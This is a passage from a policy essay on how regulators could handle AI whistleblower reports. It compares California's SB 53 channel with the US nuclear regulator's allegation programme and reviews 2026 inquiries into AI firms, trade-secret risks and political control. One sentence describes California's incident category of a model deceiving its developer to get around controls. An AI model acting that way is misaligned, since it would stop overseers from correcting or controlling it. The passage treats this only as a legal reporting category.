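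No public body seems to have published how many reports it has received through a channel for AI concerns. The first figures should come from California, where the attorney general has to report on covered employees' disclosures every year from 1 January 2027, in anonymised and aggregated form. The report need only include disclosures that the office has reviewed, and it may leave out everyone who reports under section 1102.5 instead, so a low number wouldn't show that few people had come forward. Readers will learn much more if the office also publishes how many reports it investigated, how long the investigations took and what they found.

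### The nuclear regulator's allegation programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has handled concerns of this kind for decades. It defines an allegation as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy in the activities it regulates, "the validity of which has not been established". This definition is useful because a worker doesn't have to prove a claim, or show that an accident is likely, before the NRC will look at it. Operators must also follow detailed rules on testing and record-keeping, so a false test record at a nuclear plant is usually a violation in itself.

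A worker can call a hotline, write to the commission or talk to one of the inspectors stationed at the plant. Staff who specialise in allegations record the concern. A review board normally meets within 30 days to judge how serious it is and choose what to do. The board can send the commission's own inspectors, ask the plant's operator to investigate and reply, or refer suspected deliberate wrongdoing to a separate investigations office. If the danger is immediate, the commission acts without waiting for the board to meet. The commission sends the worker a letter acknowledging the concern and, at the end, another explaining what it found.

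Asking the operator to investigate itself often makes sense, since it saves a lot of work and the operator has the records and the engineers. It would be a poor choice if a senior manager had falsified a record. The NRC therefore considers whether the request could expose the worker and whether the operator can be trusted to investigate, and its staff review the operator's answer. An AI regulator could fairly easily do the same, letting a developer investigate a box that appeared to have been ticked by mistake but investigating the case itself if an executive may have ordered it.

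The NRC typically handles hundreds of allegations a year and publishes annual figures on them. A regulator's substantiation rate, the share of allegations it confirms, is hard to interpret. If a regulator confirms 20 reports out of 100, the other 80 may have been mistaken, or the regulator may have failed to get the records it needed to check half of them. A high rate could mean that workers report only when they already have proof, which would be a bad sign if they were staying silent about their other concerns.

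The commission also treats fear of reporting as a safety problem in itself. It expects the organizations that run plants to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment," in which people can raise concerns without expecting punishment. If several workers at one plant say they are afraid to speak, inspectors can interview a whole department and compare the answers. In March 2016 the commission sent the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the Watts Bar plant, a letter about a "chilled work environment" among the plant's operators, and made the authority explain how it would fix the problem.

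The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach would suit the complaints in David Robinson's essay about OpenAI, which were hard to check because they described a culture and not one decision. The commission can ask staff whether they would report a safety problem, which is a narrower question than whether the culture is good in general. It can ask enough people that no single answer identifies anyone. Investigators can also look for specific cases of retaliation. The commission can penalise an operator for retaliating, and the worker can seek reinstatement or lost pay through the Department of Labor.

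California's attorney general has no inspectors inside AI companies and no public procedure for sorting reports about them. The office mostly enforces rules that the companies wrote for themselves. AI developers need no licence to train or release a model, whereas nuclear operators need one to run a plant, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a shutdown. The EU's AI Office comes closer to the NRC because it can demand documents, test models and restrict their sale, but it has had those powers only since August 2026.

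There are good reasons not to copy all of nuclear regulation. Reactors change slowly, and engineers have agreed for years on many of the tests they need. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, so detailed rules for AI tests would soon be out of date. The allegation programme depends less on such details than the rest of the system does. A review board, a deadline, a closing letter and an annual count would work just as well for an AI company.

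### What public bodies did in 2026

Several public bodies looked into AI companies in 2026 without waiting for new laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into major developers. The FTC can demand documents and sworn answers, and the law it enforces forbids companies to deceive consumers. If a developer advertised a model as fully tested and knew that it wasn't, the agency could treat the claim as deception, whatever the framework required. It would have a weaker case if the company had skipped a test and made no public claim about it.

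OpenAI also faced an inquiry in the Senate. Legislators can ask about conduct that is legal, which prosecutors usually can't, and they can publish the answers. But a senator alone can only request documents. A subpoena normally needs the support of the committee chair or a majority of the committee's members, so the party in control of the Senate largely decides which companies have to answer.

That control is about to pass to Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to look into the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. A caucus has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what its contacts in industry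 and government choose to tell it. These plans could give insiders a more receptive audience in 2027, though the investigations may not take place.

In Australia, a hearing dealt with OpenAI's late notice of a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A concern about late notice is easier to check than most process concerns because it depends on two dates: when the company learned of the breach and when it told the government. The government already knows when it was told, but it needs the company's internal messages and alerts to establish when the company learned of the breach. An employee who saw the first alert would be a very useful witness.

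California's reporting deadline might not have helped in a case like that. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but most categories of incident require death, injury or some other serious harm. A breach that exposed people's records without injuring anyone would have to fit the remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified either, because the legislature had narrowed several of these categories to incidents that caused harm.

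None of these inquiries needed a whistleblower to start, because the incidents were already public. They are therefore a poor guide to how the same bodies would treat a confidential report about a problem nobody else had noticed. Insiders can still send evidence to these inquiries. California's section 1102.5 also protects employees who testify about a violation before a public body holding an investigation or hearing, if they have reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred.

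### Expertise, trade secrets and political control

Companies can fairly object that few officials understand how they test their models. This is a serious problem when the dispute is about judgement, such as whether a week of testing was enough, because an official who got that wrong could delay a useful model or approve a dangerous one. It matters much less when the question is whether a company skipped a test. An investigator can find out whether a computing job ran without knowing how to design the test, just as a tax inspector can spot a forged invoice for a machine she couldn't build.

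The federal government has AI safety researchers in the Commerce Department. Under a measure that Reuters described, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. It wasn't clear which steps would count as reasonable. President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules because he thought existing powers were enough.

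Trade secrets are a reasonable worry too, since a regulator that collected developers' most sensitive files would be an attractive target for spies. In their comments on the California draft, Bullock and Arnold proposed a secure government hotline or office for AI reports, partly to assure companies that officials would handle sensitive information properly and that the risk of leaks to competitors would be low. They also warned that without a clear chain of command, officials might not know who should receive a report or act on it. SB 53 connected AI reports to an existing hotline but didn't create a specialist office. Investigators can further reduce the risk of leaks by reading sensitive files at the company, under the same kind of controls as embedded evaluators.

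Political control is the hardest of the three problems to fix. A commerce secretary works for the president, who may want a company to succeed or may be angry with it. Lau and colleagues describe a worrying case involving the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the *New York Times*, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating one of Nvidia's customers for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the department handed the case to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the handover doesn't prove interference. In November 2026 Trump also personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive. An employee with evidence against a company the president favoured would have reason to hesitate before sending it to his administration.

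Independent agencies are better protected from political pressure, but not completely. Nuclear Regulatory Commission members serve fixed terms so that they can make unpopular decisions, yet President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, but most have to win elections, and a large AI company can be an important employer and donor in their state.

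Employees are therefore better off when they can report to several recipients who answer to different people. SB 53 protects reports to both the state attorney general and federal authorities. If one office ignored the false test record, the employee could take it to the other without losing his protection. A federal law that blocked the state rules and sent every report to a single department would remove that option.
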